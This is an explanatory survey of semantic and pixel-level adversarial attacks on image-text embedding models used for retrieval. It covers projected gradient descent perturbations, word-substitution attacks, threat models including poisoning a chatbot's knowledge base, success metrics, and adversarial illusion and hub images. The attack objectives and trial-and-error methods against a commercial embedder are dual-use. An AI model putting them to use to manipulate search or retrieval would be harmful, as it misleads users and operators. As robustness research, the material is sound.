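# Semantic and pixel-level attacks on image-text embedding models used for retrieval

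## How image-text retrieval works and what an adversarial example is

Image-text retrieval finds the images in a large collection that match a sentence, or the sentences that match an image. Product search, recommendation and systems that look up material for a chatbot all use it. Most of these systems use an encoder, a neural network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, or vector, called its embedding. If the encoder is well trained, a photograph of a dog on a beach and the words "a dog on a beach" have vectors that point in similar directions, and a computer can compare directions very quickly.

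The comparison between image and text embeddings sometimes goes wrong by accident, but people can also cause errors deliberately. A pixel-level attack changes an image's pixel values, usually too slightly for anyone to notice, in order to shift its embedding. A semantic attack uses changes that people can read or recognise, such as a replaced word, a reworded query or a false caption. Both kinds of attack affect the same ranking step.

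### Training on matching pairs

Most attack studies have tested CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, or other models from that period. CLIP is a dual encoder, which uses one network to turn images into vectors and another to turn texts into vectors in the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

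The training task is to work out which text belongs to which image. Take a batch of $N$ pairs. The two networks embed all the images and all the texts, and the program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$. The contrastive loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is then

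$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first logarithm measures how well the model picks out the matching text for image $i$ from all the texts in the batch. The second measures how well it picks out the matching image for text $i$ from all the images. The loss falls when the score of a true pair rises relative to the scores of mismatched pairs. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. Radford and colleagues adjusted $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07, and capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. Each batch held 32,768 matching pairs, so each training step involved more than a billion possible image-text pairings.

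### Ranking a gallery

After training, the operator of a search system embeds every stored item in the collection, called the gallery. For text-to-image search, the system embeds the user's sentence, computes the cosine similarity between that embedding and each stored image's embedding, and ranks the images by that score. In image-to-text search, the query is an image and the gallery contains sentences.

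Finding the right image for a caption is harder than finding a right caption for an image. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Google's current embedder on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, in *Gemini Embedding 2*. The embedder ranked the right image first for 62.9% of captions and a right caption first for 78.8% of images. Part of this gap probably arises because each COCO image has several correct captions, and any of them counts.

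Retrieval depends only on the order of the scores, and a small difference can reverse that order. Suppose a photograph shows a woman with a red umbrella, and the gallery contains a true caption and a copy with "red" changed to "blue". The true caption's vector is 70 degrees from the image's vector, so its score, the cosine of that angle, is 0.34. The altered caption's vector is 68 degrees away and scores 0.37, so the search ranks the false caption first.

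These numbers are realistic for CLIP. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) found in *CLIPScore* that CLIP's image-text similarities generally run from about zero to about 0.4, so both captions in the example count as good matches. The gap between them is only two degrees, but with the multiplier at its limit of 100, the formula above would favour the false caption over the true one by about 26 to 1 ($e^{100 \times 0.0326}$).

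Scores can be even closer in real cases. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh et al., 2024) includes a picture of brown grass for which CLIP scored "brown grass" at 0.236 and "blue grass" at 0.240. The angles between the image embedding and the two caption embeddings differ by about a quarter of a degree.

### Fused models and newer embedders

A dual encoder processes the image and the text separately and compares only the two final vectors. A fused model adds a network that processes the image and text together. *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced ALBEF, a fused model that attack researchers have often used. ALBEF has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained with a contrastive loss much like CLIP's, and a third network that combines their features and outputs the probability that the image and text match.

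Running the joint network on every pair in a large gallery would take far too long, so ALBEF searches in two stages. Cosine similarity first picks the $k$ best candidates, and the joint network then reorders them. On Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs, the second stage raised average recall from 97.3% to about 98.6% for finding captions, and from 91% to about 94% for finding images. Recall@k is the share of queries with a correct item among the first $k$ results, and these figures average it over $k$ = 1, 5 and 10. An attacker can exploit the first stage because an item that drops out of the first-stage candidates never reaches the joint network, however well it matches the query.

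Many newer embedders start from a multimodal language model, the kind behind chatbots that accept pictures. One network handles every kind of input, including an image and a text together. In *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put an instruction before each item ("Represent the user's input", by default) and use the network's internal state at the last token as the embedding. The same picture can therefore have different embeddings under different instructions. *Beyond Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the ability to follow instructions as a core advantage over dual encoders.

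The ranking step has changed much less. The Gemini and Qwen embedders are both trained with a contrastive loss, embed the query and item separately, and compare them by cosine similarity, so the umbrella arithmetic still applies. The Qwen release also includes a separate reranker that does the same job as ALBEF's second stage. It takes a query and a candidate together and estimates the probability that the answer to whether they match is "yes".

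Both teams trained with hard negatives, wrong items that closely resemble the right one, whereas CLIP's wrong answers were just the other items in the batch. Hard negatives could make the newer embedders harder to fool with semantic attacks that change a single word, but ordinary recall scores can't show whether they do. Attackers can study at least one current model directly, because the weights of *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), a small embedder for text, images and audio, are public.

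### The worst image within a budget

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible change to a photograph could alter an image classifier's prediction arbitrarily. The experimenters searched for this change rather than adding random noise.

A search needs limits, or the attacker could just swap in a different picture. The usual limit is a pixel budget $\epsilon$, the most that any single pixel value may change. In retrieval there is no class label to get wrong, so the attacker goes after the similarity score:

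$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; \cos\big(f(x'),\, g(t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p}\,|x'_{p} - x_{p}| \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $t$ its true caption, $f$ the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder, and $p$ runs over all the pixel values. $x^{*}$ is the image within the budget that matches its caption least. An attacker can instead maximise the image's similarity to a chosen sentence, which raises its rank in searches where it doesn't belong. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the formula that pushes the image away from several of its captions at once.

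A common budget is 2/255. An ordinary digital image stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 2/255 therefore lets each stored number change by at most two, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 118 to 122. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained the reasoning behind such small limits in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Storage discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should not change its answer because of one. Many small changes can still add up to a large effect. The version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers, and the attack can adjust all of them.

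The standard way to search is projected gradient descent:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient, which tells for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would hurt the match with the caption.
3. Move every pixel value a small fixed step in the harmful direction.
4. Wherever a value has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
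5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with $\alpha$ for the step size, $\Pi$ for the projection and $L$ for the quantity the attacker wants to raise (here, the cosine with its sign reversed), each round computes

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(x^{k}))\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues took a single large step, while *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes a repeated version with small steps and clipping. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues examined how close the repeated method comes to the worst case. They restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This suggests, but does not prove, that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. The networks they tested were classifiers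 of handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, not retrieval encoders.

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. What an attacker can do without them is a matter of the threat model.

### Why text needs another method

A pixel value can change by a small step, from 120 to 119 or 121, but the word "brown" cannot. A gradient may point from "brown" towards another point in the model's word-embedding space, but usually no word corresponds to that point, so an attacker changing text has to try actual replacement words.

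In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) used both methods on CLIP, ALBEF and a second fused model, TCL. For images, they ran ten steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 2/255. For text, they allowed one token (a word or piece of a word) to change and searched a list of ten candidate replacements for the change that moved the embedding furthest. A twelve-word caption has at most 120 such variants. Nobody has a way to convert one budget into the other, so it is hard to tell from such experiments whether images or captions are more vulnerable.

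A more serious problem is that limiting an attack to one changed word doesn't guarantee that the text keeps its meaning, whereas a picture still shows the same thing after a pixel change of 2/255. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give the example of Shakespeare's line about comparing someone to a summer's day. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning but leaves the sentence grammatical. They argue that no change to a text is truly indistinguishable, and that attackers must meet linguistic conditions instead. Depending on the attack's purpose, the new text should keep the meaning, stay grammatical, overlap with the original or avoid suspicion.

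Attacks often fail to meet these conditions. Morris and colleagues examined two methods that swap words for supposed synonyms to fool classifiers of film and business reviews. One of them turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated whether the changes preserved meaning on a scale of 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree", and the two methods averaged 3.28 and 2.70. When the researchers tightened the conditions on the better-rated method, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. These were text classifiers, so the figures don't carry over to image-text encoders, but the same problem can arise there. As *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out, an edit that changes the correct answer defeats the purpose of the attack. If a "synonym" makes a caption false of its image, the encoder should give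 the pair a lower score, and it is a mistake to count that drop as a successful attack.

### Two opposite errors

It therefore matters which kind of edit an experimenter has made. A meaning-preserving edit changes the wording and should leave the ranking as it was. A meaning-altering edit makes the text false of its image and should lower its rank. Kamath and colleagues put the requirement in symbols. For an image $i$, a true caption $c$, a reworded true caption $c_p$ and a false caption $c_n$, the scores should satisfy

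$$s(c_p, i) \approx s(c, i) \quad \text{and} \quad s(c_n, i) < s(c, i)$$

A model's score may shift after a change that doesn't matter, or fail to drop after one that does. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found both faults in deep networks generally, describing them as excess sensitivity to irrelevant changes and excess invariance to relevant ones. The classic pixel-level attack exploits excess sensitivity by moving an image's embedding without changing what the image shows. Semantic attacks can exploit either fault. A harmless rewording that causes the model to miss the right image exploits excess sensitivity, while a false caption that outranks the true one exploits excess invariance.

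Making a classifier less sensitive to small changes can make it miss changes that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a classifier of handwritten digits. For 87% of test images, it was mathematically guaranteed to keep the same answer when pixels changed by up to 0.4 of the brightness range. The researchers redrew digits by hand within that limit until people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with the human readers on only 12% of these images, because it kept its old answers, as guaranteed, when it should have changed them. The limit was set in pixel values, and distance in pixel values does not track what people see. Counting changed words has the same weakness, since replacing "brown" with "blue" or with "chestnut" changes one word in either case, although chestnut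 is a shade of brown and blue is a different color.

The grass picture shows the trade-off in an image-text encoder. The original CLIP scored "blue grass" above "brown grass". A version that other researchers had retrained on hard negatives ordered the two correctly, with 0.152 for "brown grass" and 0.143 for "blue grass", but it gave "chestnut grass", which is also true, only 0.134. The harmless change from "brown" to "chestnut" lowered the score so much that a true caption again ranked below the false one.

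Both errors can occur without an attacker. Kamath and colleagues tested the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP on 27,443 captions with one word or phrase replaced. It scored the original caption above the false one in 61.6% of cases, against 50% for guessing. The original and a second true caption both scored above the false one in 46.8% of cases, against 33.3% for guessing and an estimated 97% for people. In another 23.2%, the false caption scored between the two true ones. The replacements came from fixed rules, without a search for the most damaging ones, so an attacker free to choose among many edits should be able to do more damage.

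Sorting edits into the two kinds takes some judgement. Kamath and colleagues counted "cutting board near pan" as a rewording of "cutting board next to pan", although "near" is slightly weaker. They therefore required only that both score higher than "cutting board far from pan", not that the two score equally.

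## Threat models and measures of success

A misleading caption does harm only if an attacker can get it into the system. Researchers use a threat model to specify what the attacker can edit, what they know about the encoder, what they want, and how large a change they can make. Two studies can both report a 40% success rate but describe very different dangers if one attacker had the encoder's weights and the other could only submit searches.

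### What attackers can edit, know and want

An attacker might edit a query, a stored caption, a stored image or an encoder's training data. Researchers use the term "poisoning" for attacks that plant new items in a gallery, knowledge base or training set.

A white-box attacker has the encoder's weights and can compute gradients. A grey-box attacker sees only similarity scores or embeddings, but can still try many edits and keep the one that works best. *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* (Ahn, Yun and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write false captions and CLIP's embeddings to find which of them scored well. A black-box attacker has neither weights nor scores, and so usually builds the attack on another encoder, called a surrogate, and hopes that it also works on the target. If it does, the attack is said to transfer.

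The attacker may want to hide one item, promote one item or disrupt search for everyone. Most benchmarks average over thousands of queries, which measures disruption. Real attackers more often care about a single item, and an average barely reflects how one item ranks. An attack that lowers recall by one point could still put one planted product at the top of every search for "running shoes".

The limit on the edit may be a pixel budget, a number of words or characters, or a requirement that people don't notice the change. This limit should follow from the attacker's situation. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who distributes pirated PDFs and alters them to get past a filter. The readers know the file has changed and don't mind as long as the meaning survives, so this attacker doesn't need to avoid suspicion.

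### Which attacks are realistic

The table below rests on who normally has access to what, and not on a count of recorded attacks.

| Setting | What an outsider can usually edit | Likely aim | What they can usually see | What limits the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search engine | Images and captions on their own site | Promote their own pages | The order of the results | Spam filters, and visitors who see the page |
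| Online shop | Photos and text of their own listings | Promote a product, or hide a banned one from moderators | The order of the results | Buyers must still recognise the product |
| Knowledge base behind a chatbot | Documents that they upload, or publish where the system collects them | Get a false item retrieved for a chosen question | Often only the chatbot's answers | Possibly very little, if nobody reads the documents |

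All three attackers start with black-box access. If the operator uses an encoder with public weights, such as EmbeddingGemma 2, an attacker who guesses which encoder it is can download a copy and run a white-box attack on it.

Editing someone else's stored image or caption is much less plausible. A person with that access could usually delete the item instead. An outsider who wants to push a rival's product down the results has to outrank it. Hiding an item makes more sense for its owner, such as a seller who wants buyers to find a listing but moderators to miss it.

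Attacks on queries are also hard to motivate, since a person who types a strange query mostly spoils their own results. Exceptions include a user trying to get past a filter on banned searches, or a faulty program that rewrites queries before the search. But experiments with edited queries mainly measure how well a search handles ordinary typing. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) therefore uses typos, changes of case, keyword-style queries and paraphrases.

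To poison the training data, an attacker must publish the material before the developer collects it, then wait for someone to train and adopt the encoder. This attack is most plausible against encoders trained on pages gathered from the open web.

### Counting right and wrong answers

The simplest measure of damage is the fall in Recall@1, the share of queries for which a correct item comes first. Write $R$ for Recall@1 before the attack and $R'$ for Recall@1 after it. The fall is $R - R'$, in percentage points. Park, Um and colleagues (2023), in *RoCOCO*, also divide it by the starting value, which gives the drop rate:

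$$\text{drop rate} = \frac{R - R'}{R}$$

Dividing the fall in accuracy by the starting accuracy matters when encoders start from different levels. A fall of 20 points removes a quarter of the correct answers for an encoder that starts at 80%, but half of them for one that starts at 40%.

An attack success rate counts attempts one by one. Let $c_i$ be 1 if query $i$ was right before the attack and 0 otherwise, and let $a_i$ be the same after the attack. A common version counts only the queries that began right:

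$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,(1 - a_i)}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Some studies divide by all queries instead, or add further conditions, so the same three letters can stand for different quantities.

Neither formula records what replaced the right answer. Park and colleagues tested 14 models, including CLIP, ALBEF and the fused model BLIP, by adding 25,000 altered captions to a gallery of 25,000 true ones. Their Recall Score of Manipulated Samples, or RSMS, is the share of all $N$ queries for which an altered item comes first:

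$$\text{RSMS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{the top item for query } i \text{ is altered}]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

Suppose a search uses 100 images as queries and ranks a correct caption first for 80 of them. An attacker then adds altered captions to the gallery and faint noise to the query images. After the attack, the search ranks a correct caption first for 48 queries, all from the original 80. Altered captions rank first for 20 of the 100 queries.

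| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 before | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Recall@1 after | 48 / 100 | 48% |
| Fall in Recall@1 | 80 − 48 | 32 points |
| Drop rate | 32 / 80 | 40% |
| Attack success rate among queries that began right | 32 / 80 | 40% |
| Attack success rate among all queries | 32 / 100 | 32% |
| RSMS | 20 / 100 | 20% |

The headline figure for the same attack could therefore be 20%, 32% or 40%. The drop rate matches the first success rate only because every query that failed before the attack also failed after it. If the noise had corrected five of those queries, Recall@1 after the attack would be 53% and the drop rate about 34%, but that success rate would still be 40%.

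The example includes noise because, with a dual encoder, an attacker who only adds captions could not produce these numbers. A new caption doesn't change the score of any existing caption, so a right answer can lose first place only to an added caption, and 32 losses would require altered captions to rank first for at least 32 queries. Here at least 12 of the losses must come from the noise. When an attacker only adds items, RSMS is often larger than the fall in recall, because altered captions also displace answers that were already wrong. In one of the RoCOCO tests, a version of BLIP lost 33 points of Recall@1, while altered captions ranked first for 44% of the queries.

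Adding items also makes any search harder, even if the items are benign. A useful control would add the same number of ordinary captions and measure how far recall falls.

### Comparing whole rankings

Recall@1 ignores everything below first place, and it needs a list of correct answers. Rank-biased overlap needs no such list. It compares the ranking before an edit with the ranking after it and gives more weight to the top. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced it in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, and Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, restate the standard definition. Take the first $d$ items of each ranking, count the items that appear in both, and divide by $d$. This gives the agreement $A_d$ at depth $d$. Then

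$$\text{RBO}(p) = \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} A_d\, p^{d}$$

Identical rankings score 1, and rankings with nothing in common score 0. The number $p$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights shrink with depth. A small $p$ puts nearly all the weight on the first few places.

The choice of $p$ can decide what a study finds. Suppose that an edit swaps the first two results and leaves everything else alone. The agreement is 0 at depth 1 and 1 at every other depth, and the sum works out to exactly $p$. Tran and Rossetto set $p$ to 0.99 and define

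$$\text{instability} = 1 - \text{RBO}(0.99)$$

so this swap gives an instability of 0.01. If the right answer was first and is now second, the query has gone from success to failure by Recall@1, yet the instability score has hardly moved. At $p = 0.99$, depths 1 to 10 carry less than 10% of the total weight. At $p = 0.9$ they carry about 65%. A high $p$ suits a professional searching through hundreds of video clips better than a shopper who looks at one screen. Tran and Rossetto also report how many of the top $k$ results survive each edit, for several values of $k$, and this shows changes near the top more directly.

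The formula for rank-biased overlap that they print is not the standard one:

$$(1-p)\sum_{k} \frac{p^{k-1}}{k}\cdot\frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{|A_k \cup B_k|}$$

Here $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the top $k$ items of the two rankings. The formula divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in the two lists, then divides the result by $k$. Two identical rankings would score at most 0.047 at $p = 0.99$, so an unchanged query would have an instability of about 0.95. This is probably an error in the write-up. Readers can check the public code to see which formula produced the results.

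The standard version also has a practical problem, because its sum runs to infinity but a real list of results is finite. If a program stops adding at depth 100, two identical lists score only 0.63 at $p = 0.99$. Corsi and Urbano explain that researchers usually report a value extrapolated from the visible part of the lists, and can also compute upper and lower bounds.

Brittleness is a further measure from Tran and Rossetto. It asks whether the ranking changed a lot for a small movement of the query's embedding:

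$$\mathcal{B} = \log\left(\frac{\text{instability} \times D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{edit}}}\right)$$

$D_{\text{edit}}$ is the cosine distance between the original query and its edited version. $D_{\text{between}}$ is the average distance between different original queries, which adjusts for how widely an encoder spreads its embeddings.

Suppose an encoder has $D_{\text{between}}$ = 0.5. An added full stop moves the query by 0.02 and causes an instability of 0.2, so its brittleness is log 5, or about 1.6 with natural logarithms. A paraphrase moves the query by 0.3 and causes an instability of 0.6, so its brittleness is log 1, which is 0. The full stop is worse by this measure, although the paraphrase disturbed the results three times as much. Brittleness therefore helps to locate a fault in the encoder, but it does not measure harm to the person searching. It is also undefined when neither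 the embedding nor the ranking moves, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This happens when only capitals change, since some encoders convert all text to lower case.

None of the three ranking measures can be calculated for the 100 queries above because they require the full lists. Brittleness also requires the embeddings.

### The four conditions of the MAC benchmark

A false caption that outranks the true one looks like a clear success, but the count can go wrong if the "false" caption is actually true, or if it has nothing to do with the original. Ahn and colleagues built the benchmark MAC (Multimodal Adversarial Compositionality) to exclude such cases. Let $x$ be an image, $t$ its true caption and $\tilde{t}$ the altered caption. The attack succeeds only if all of these hold:

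1. The altered caption scores above the true one: $\cos(f(x), g(\tilde{t})) > \cos(f(x), g(t))$, where $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders.
2. The true caption does not entail the altered one. Several language models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, each give an entailment score $l_j(t, \tilde{t})$, and every score must be below 0.5.
3. The altered caption stays close to the original in wording: $d_E(t, \tilde{t}) < L/2$. Here $d_E$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, and $L$ is the average caption length in the dataset. For COCO the limit is about 5.2 tokens.
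4. The altered caption obeys the rules set for the attack. If the task is to swap two words, the caption must do that and nothing else, and the rules can also forbid easy tricks such as inserting "not".

Write $s^c_i$, $s^u_i$, $s^d_i$ and $s^a_i$ for the four results on pair $i$, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The success rate over $M$ pairs is

$$R_{\text{MAC}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s^c_i\, s^u_i\, s^d_i\, s^a_i$$

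The product is zero if any condition is not met. The extra conditions can rule out most of the apparent successes. With CLIP as the target, for example, one set of one-word replacements from RoCOCO beat the true caption in 24% of cases but met all four conditions in only 2%.

The second condition is the weakest, because the models that check it are not given the image. "A dog on a beach" does not entail "a brown dog on a beach", so the second caption passes even though the dog in the photograph may well be brown. Ahn and colleagues compared the automatic verdicts with those of five people on 50 video captions and found good agreement, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) above 0.9 whether or not the people saw the video. However, the sample was small and came from the video part of the benchmark.

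Success rates are comparable only at the same number of attempts. The language model may write several captions for each image, and the attack succeeds if any of them meets all the conditions. With the same prompt, going from one attempt to four raised success against CLIP from about 7% to 19%. Ahn and colleagues also measure how varied the edits are, because an attack that always inserts the same few words is easy to filter out.

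### Word substitutions that change the meaning

The opposite problem affects attacks meant to preserve a text's meaning. If the edit changes the meaning, a lower score is not an encoder error, and counting it as a success inflates the success rate.

Searching for the most damaging edit favours invalid edits, meaning those that change what the text says. An attacker who tries ten replacement words and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest will tend to pick a word that changes the meaning, because a good encoder moves the embedding furthest for those words. This bias is stronger with better encoders.

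The candidate words in a word-substitution attack often include some that would change the text's meaning. Several attacks, including BERT-Attack, take their candidates from a language model that predicts which words fit a given position, and both "good" and "bad" fit in "a ___ film". Zhang, Yi and Sang adapted BERT-Attack for captions in their attack on CLIP and ALBEF.

The best evidence on how often meaning changes comes from attacks on sentiment classifiers, which sort reviews into positive and negative. The previous section gave the low human ratings that Morris and colleagues reported for two of these attacks. They also showed that loose rules distort comparisons between attacks. When they ran the search methods of TextFooler and the older GeneticAttack under the same rules, GeneticAttack's did slightly better, although TextFooler's higher published success rate had suggested the opposite.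 GeneticAttack's search succeeded 95% of the time and TextFooler's 91% under TextFooler's loose rules, compared with 12% and 11% under strict ones. Changing the rules therefore shifted the success rate by about 80 points, far more than the difference of at most four points between the search methods.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label the sentiment of reviews, some of them altered by one of nine word-level attacks. All the altered reviews had fooled a classifier. Readers disagreed with the original label on 28.1% of the altered reviews and 11.2% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for roughly 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

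Results varied widely around the average from one attack to another. Readers gave reviews altered by TextFooler their original label 86% of the time, close to the 89% for unaltered text. The figure was 71% for BERT-Attack and only 55% for BAE and CLARE, which also use a language model to propose words. Guessing between the two possible labels would give about 50%.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann et al., 2025), which studies CLIP, cites a higher figure of 56.5% as the share of one method's attacks that change a sentence's meaning. It gives the difficulty of preserving meaning as the reason for studying character edits instead. The figure comes from a preliminary check in an appendix of *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia et al., 2022). Four people labeled the sentiment of altered versions of 100 film-review sentences that both TextGrad and BAE had attacked successfully. On average,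 43.5% of the TextGrad versions kept the original label, and 56.5% is the remainder.

The original check measured changes in sentiment, not meaning in general, and used a small sample with no unaltered sentences for comparison. Some of the 56.5% is probably ordinary disagreement between readers. Still, 43.5% is less than guessing would give, so people more often than not read the altered sentence as having the opposite sentiment. For BAE, which both teams tested, 60% of labels changed in this check and 45% in the much larger survey. The survey deserves more weight, but both rates are far too high for attacks that are supposed to preserve meaning.

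The effect on success rates can be large. If an attack fools the model in a share $S$ of attempts, and only a share $v$ of those successes is valid, the share of attempts that give a valid success is

$$S_{\text{valid}} = S \times v$$

TextGrad fooled a standard classifier on 93.5% of the film reviews. Multiplying by $v$ = 0.435 reduces this to about 41%, less than half the apparent success rate. The estimate is rough because the 100 sentences were ones on which both attacks had succeeded.

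Another human evaluation, *Elephant in the Room* (2020), also found that every attack it tested got better results by preserving less of the original sentiment. Valid attacks do exist. Morris and colleagues give an example in which changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" switched a classifier's prediction from negative to positive.

None of these studies showed people a picture. An edit must preserve more of a sentence's meaning for retrieval than for sentiment analysis, since changing "a man riding a horse" to "a man riding a cow" makes the sentence no more negative but describes a different photograph. Attacks on captions may therefore produce even more invalid edits than these figures suggest. On the other hand, caption attacks often change only one word, whereas TextGrad could change up to a quarter of the words in a sentence.

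### Why pixels and words have no common scale

Changing fewer words doesn't reliably make an edit valid. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether readers still gave the text its original label, although more changes made a text less clear and more suspicious. Even a one-word budget can't guarantee a valid edit, whereas a pixel budget of 2/255 can.

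Character budgets have a milder version of the same fault, since changing one letter turns "cat" into "car". Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore rejected any edit that created a new English word in their retrieval tests. They allowed pixel changes of 2/255 in images and one or two character edits in text. Both budgets are sensibly small for their medium, but they are not necessarily equivalent.

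Counting the possible edits doesn't give a common scale either. With up to five permitted settings for each pixel value, an image for CLIP has as many as $5^{150{,}528}$ variants, a number with more than 105,000 digits, compared with the 120 variants of a twelve-word caption. But the caption variants may include one that replaces "horse" with "cow", while nearly all of the image variants look the same to people and have almost the same embedding. The distance an edit moves the embedding is no better a scale, because it is the damage the experiment is meant to measure.

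Even within one medium, the size of the budget can determine the result. Hou and colleagues found that TextFooler succeeded against the same classifier on 15% of sentences when it could change 5% of the words, 43% at 10%, and 83% at 25%. A comparison between a single text budget and a single pixel budget could therefore favour either kind of attack, depending on which budgets the researchers choose.

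A fair comparison of semantic and pixel-level attacks would use the same encoder, queries and gallery, and give both attackers the same knowledge and aim. It would report success over a range of edit budgets, alongside the effect of random edits of the same size. It would also limit how much each attacker can search, because ten steps of gradient descent and 120 trial captions are different amounts of work. Most importantly, people would judge the edited images and texts by the same question, such as whether the picture and the sentence still match, and only the edits that passed would count.

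The outcome would still depend on the question. If the question is whether anybody notices the edit, pixel noise has a large advantage over text edits, because readers in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues judged 60% of the altered texts to be computer-generated, against 21% of the unaltered ones. An attacker who can only type into a caption field can't use the pixel attack, so its success rate has no bearing on the risk.

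## Experiments that perturb pixels

In most pixel experiments on retrieval, the attacker adds noise to an image they upload to a gallery, trying to make it turn up in searches where it doesn't belong. This works very well on CLIP and related models if the attacker has the encoder's weights. Some newer encoders, built to search pages of documents, have been more resistant.

### Moving an image next to an unrelated text

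Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, paired images with unrelated texts and searched for noise that would bring the two embeddings together. People still see the original picture, but its vector lies close to that of the attacker's text. The researchers call such a picture an adversarial illusion. They used 7,500 steps of projected gradient descent to maximise the similarity between image and text, compared with the ten steps that Zhang, Yi and Sang used on CLIP.

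The researchers mainly attacked ImageBind, an encoder that extends a CLIP model to sound, thermal images and other inputs. They took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and assigned each a random target label. They then checked whether ImageBind ranked that label first.

| Image | Label tested | Label ranks first | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
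| Unaltered | True | 67% | 0.29 |
| Unaltered | Random target | 0% | 0.09 |
| Noise up to 1/255 | Random target | 93% | 0.57 |
| Noise up to 4/255 | Random target | 100% | 0.87 |
| Noise up to 16/255 | Random target | 100% | 0.96 |

Even a budget of 1/255 moved the average image from about 85 degrees away from the target label to about 55, while true pairs are about 73 degrees apart. The false label is therefore about 18 degrees closer to the image than a true match would typically be, compared with a two-degree advantage for the false caption in the umbrella example. True pairs match so loosely in this kind of encoder that an attack can score well above them. The test was classification, which amounts to searching a short list of labels, but an image at 55 degrees from a sentence, a cosine similarity of 0.57, would also rank above most true matches in an image search.

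A grey-box attacker can find a working perturbation by trial and error. With pixel changes capped at 16/255, this succeeded against ImageBind for 98% of images, after about 19,000 tries per image. It also succeeded for 30% of 50 images against Titan, a commercial Amazon embedder with secret weights. Starting from images already perturbed to fool public encoders raised Titan's rate to 42%, at a cost of about $1.08 per image in Amazon fees.

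### One image for thousands of searches

An illusion targets one text, but Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, made images that rank first for thousands of texts. In high-dimensional spaces, a few items happen to lie near many unrelated queries. These items are called hubs, and the researchers created them on purpose.

They start from a sample of queries $Q$, scale each query's embedding $g(q)$ to length 1, and take the average:

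$$c = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\frac{g(q)}{\lVert g(q)\rVert}$$

Then they look for noise $\delta$ that turns the image's embedding $f(x+\delta)$ towards that average:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, c\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_p |\delta_p| \le \epsilon$$

The average, $c$, is a good target because the image's mean cosine similarity to the sample queries is exactly $v \cdot c$, where $v$ is the image's embedding scaled to length 1. This product is largest when $v$ points the same way as $c$. The attacker can therefore compute $c$ once and no longer needs the individual queries.

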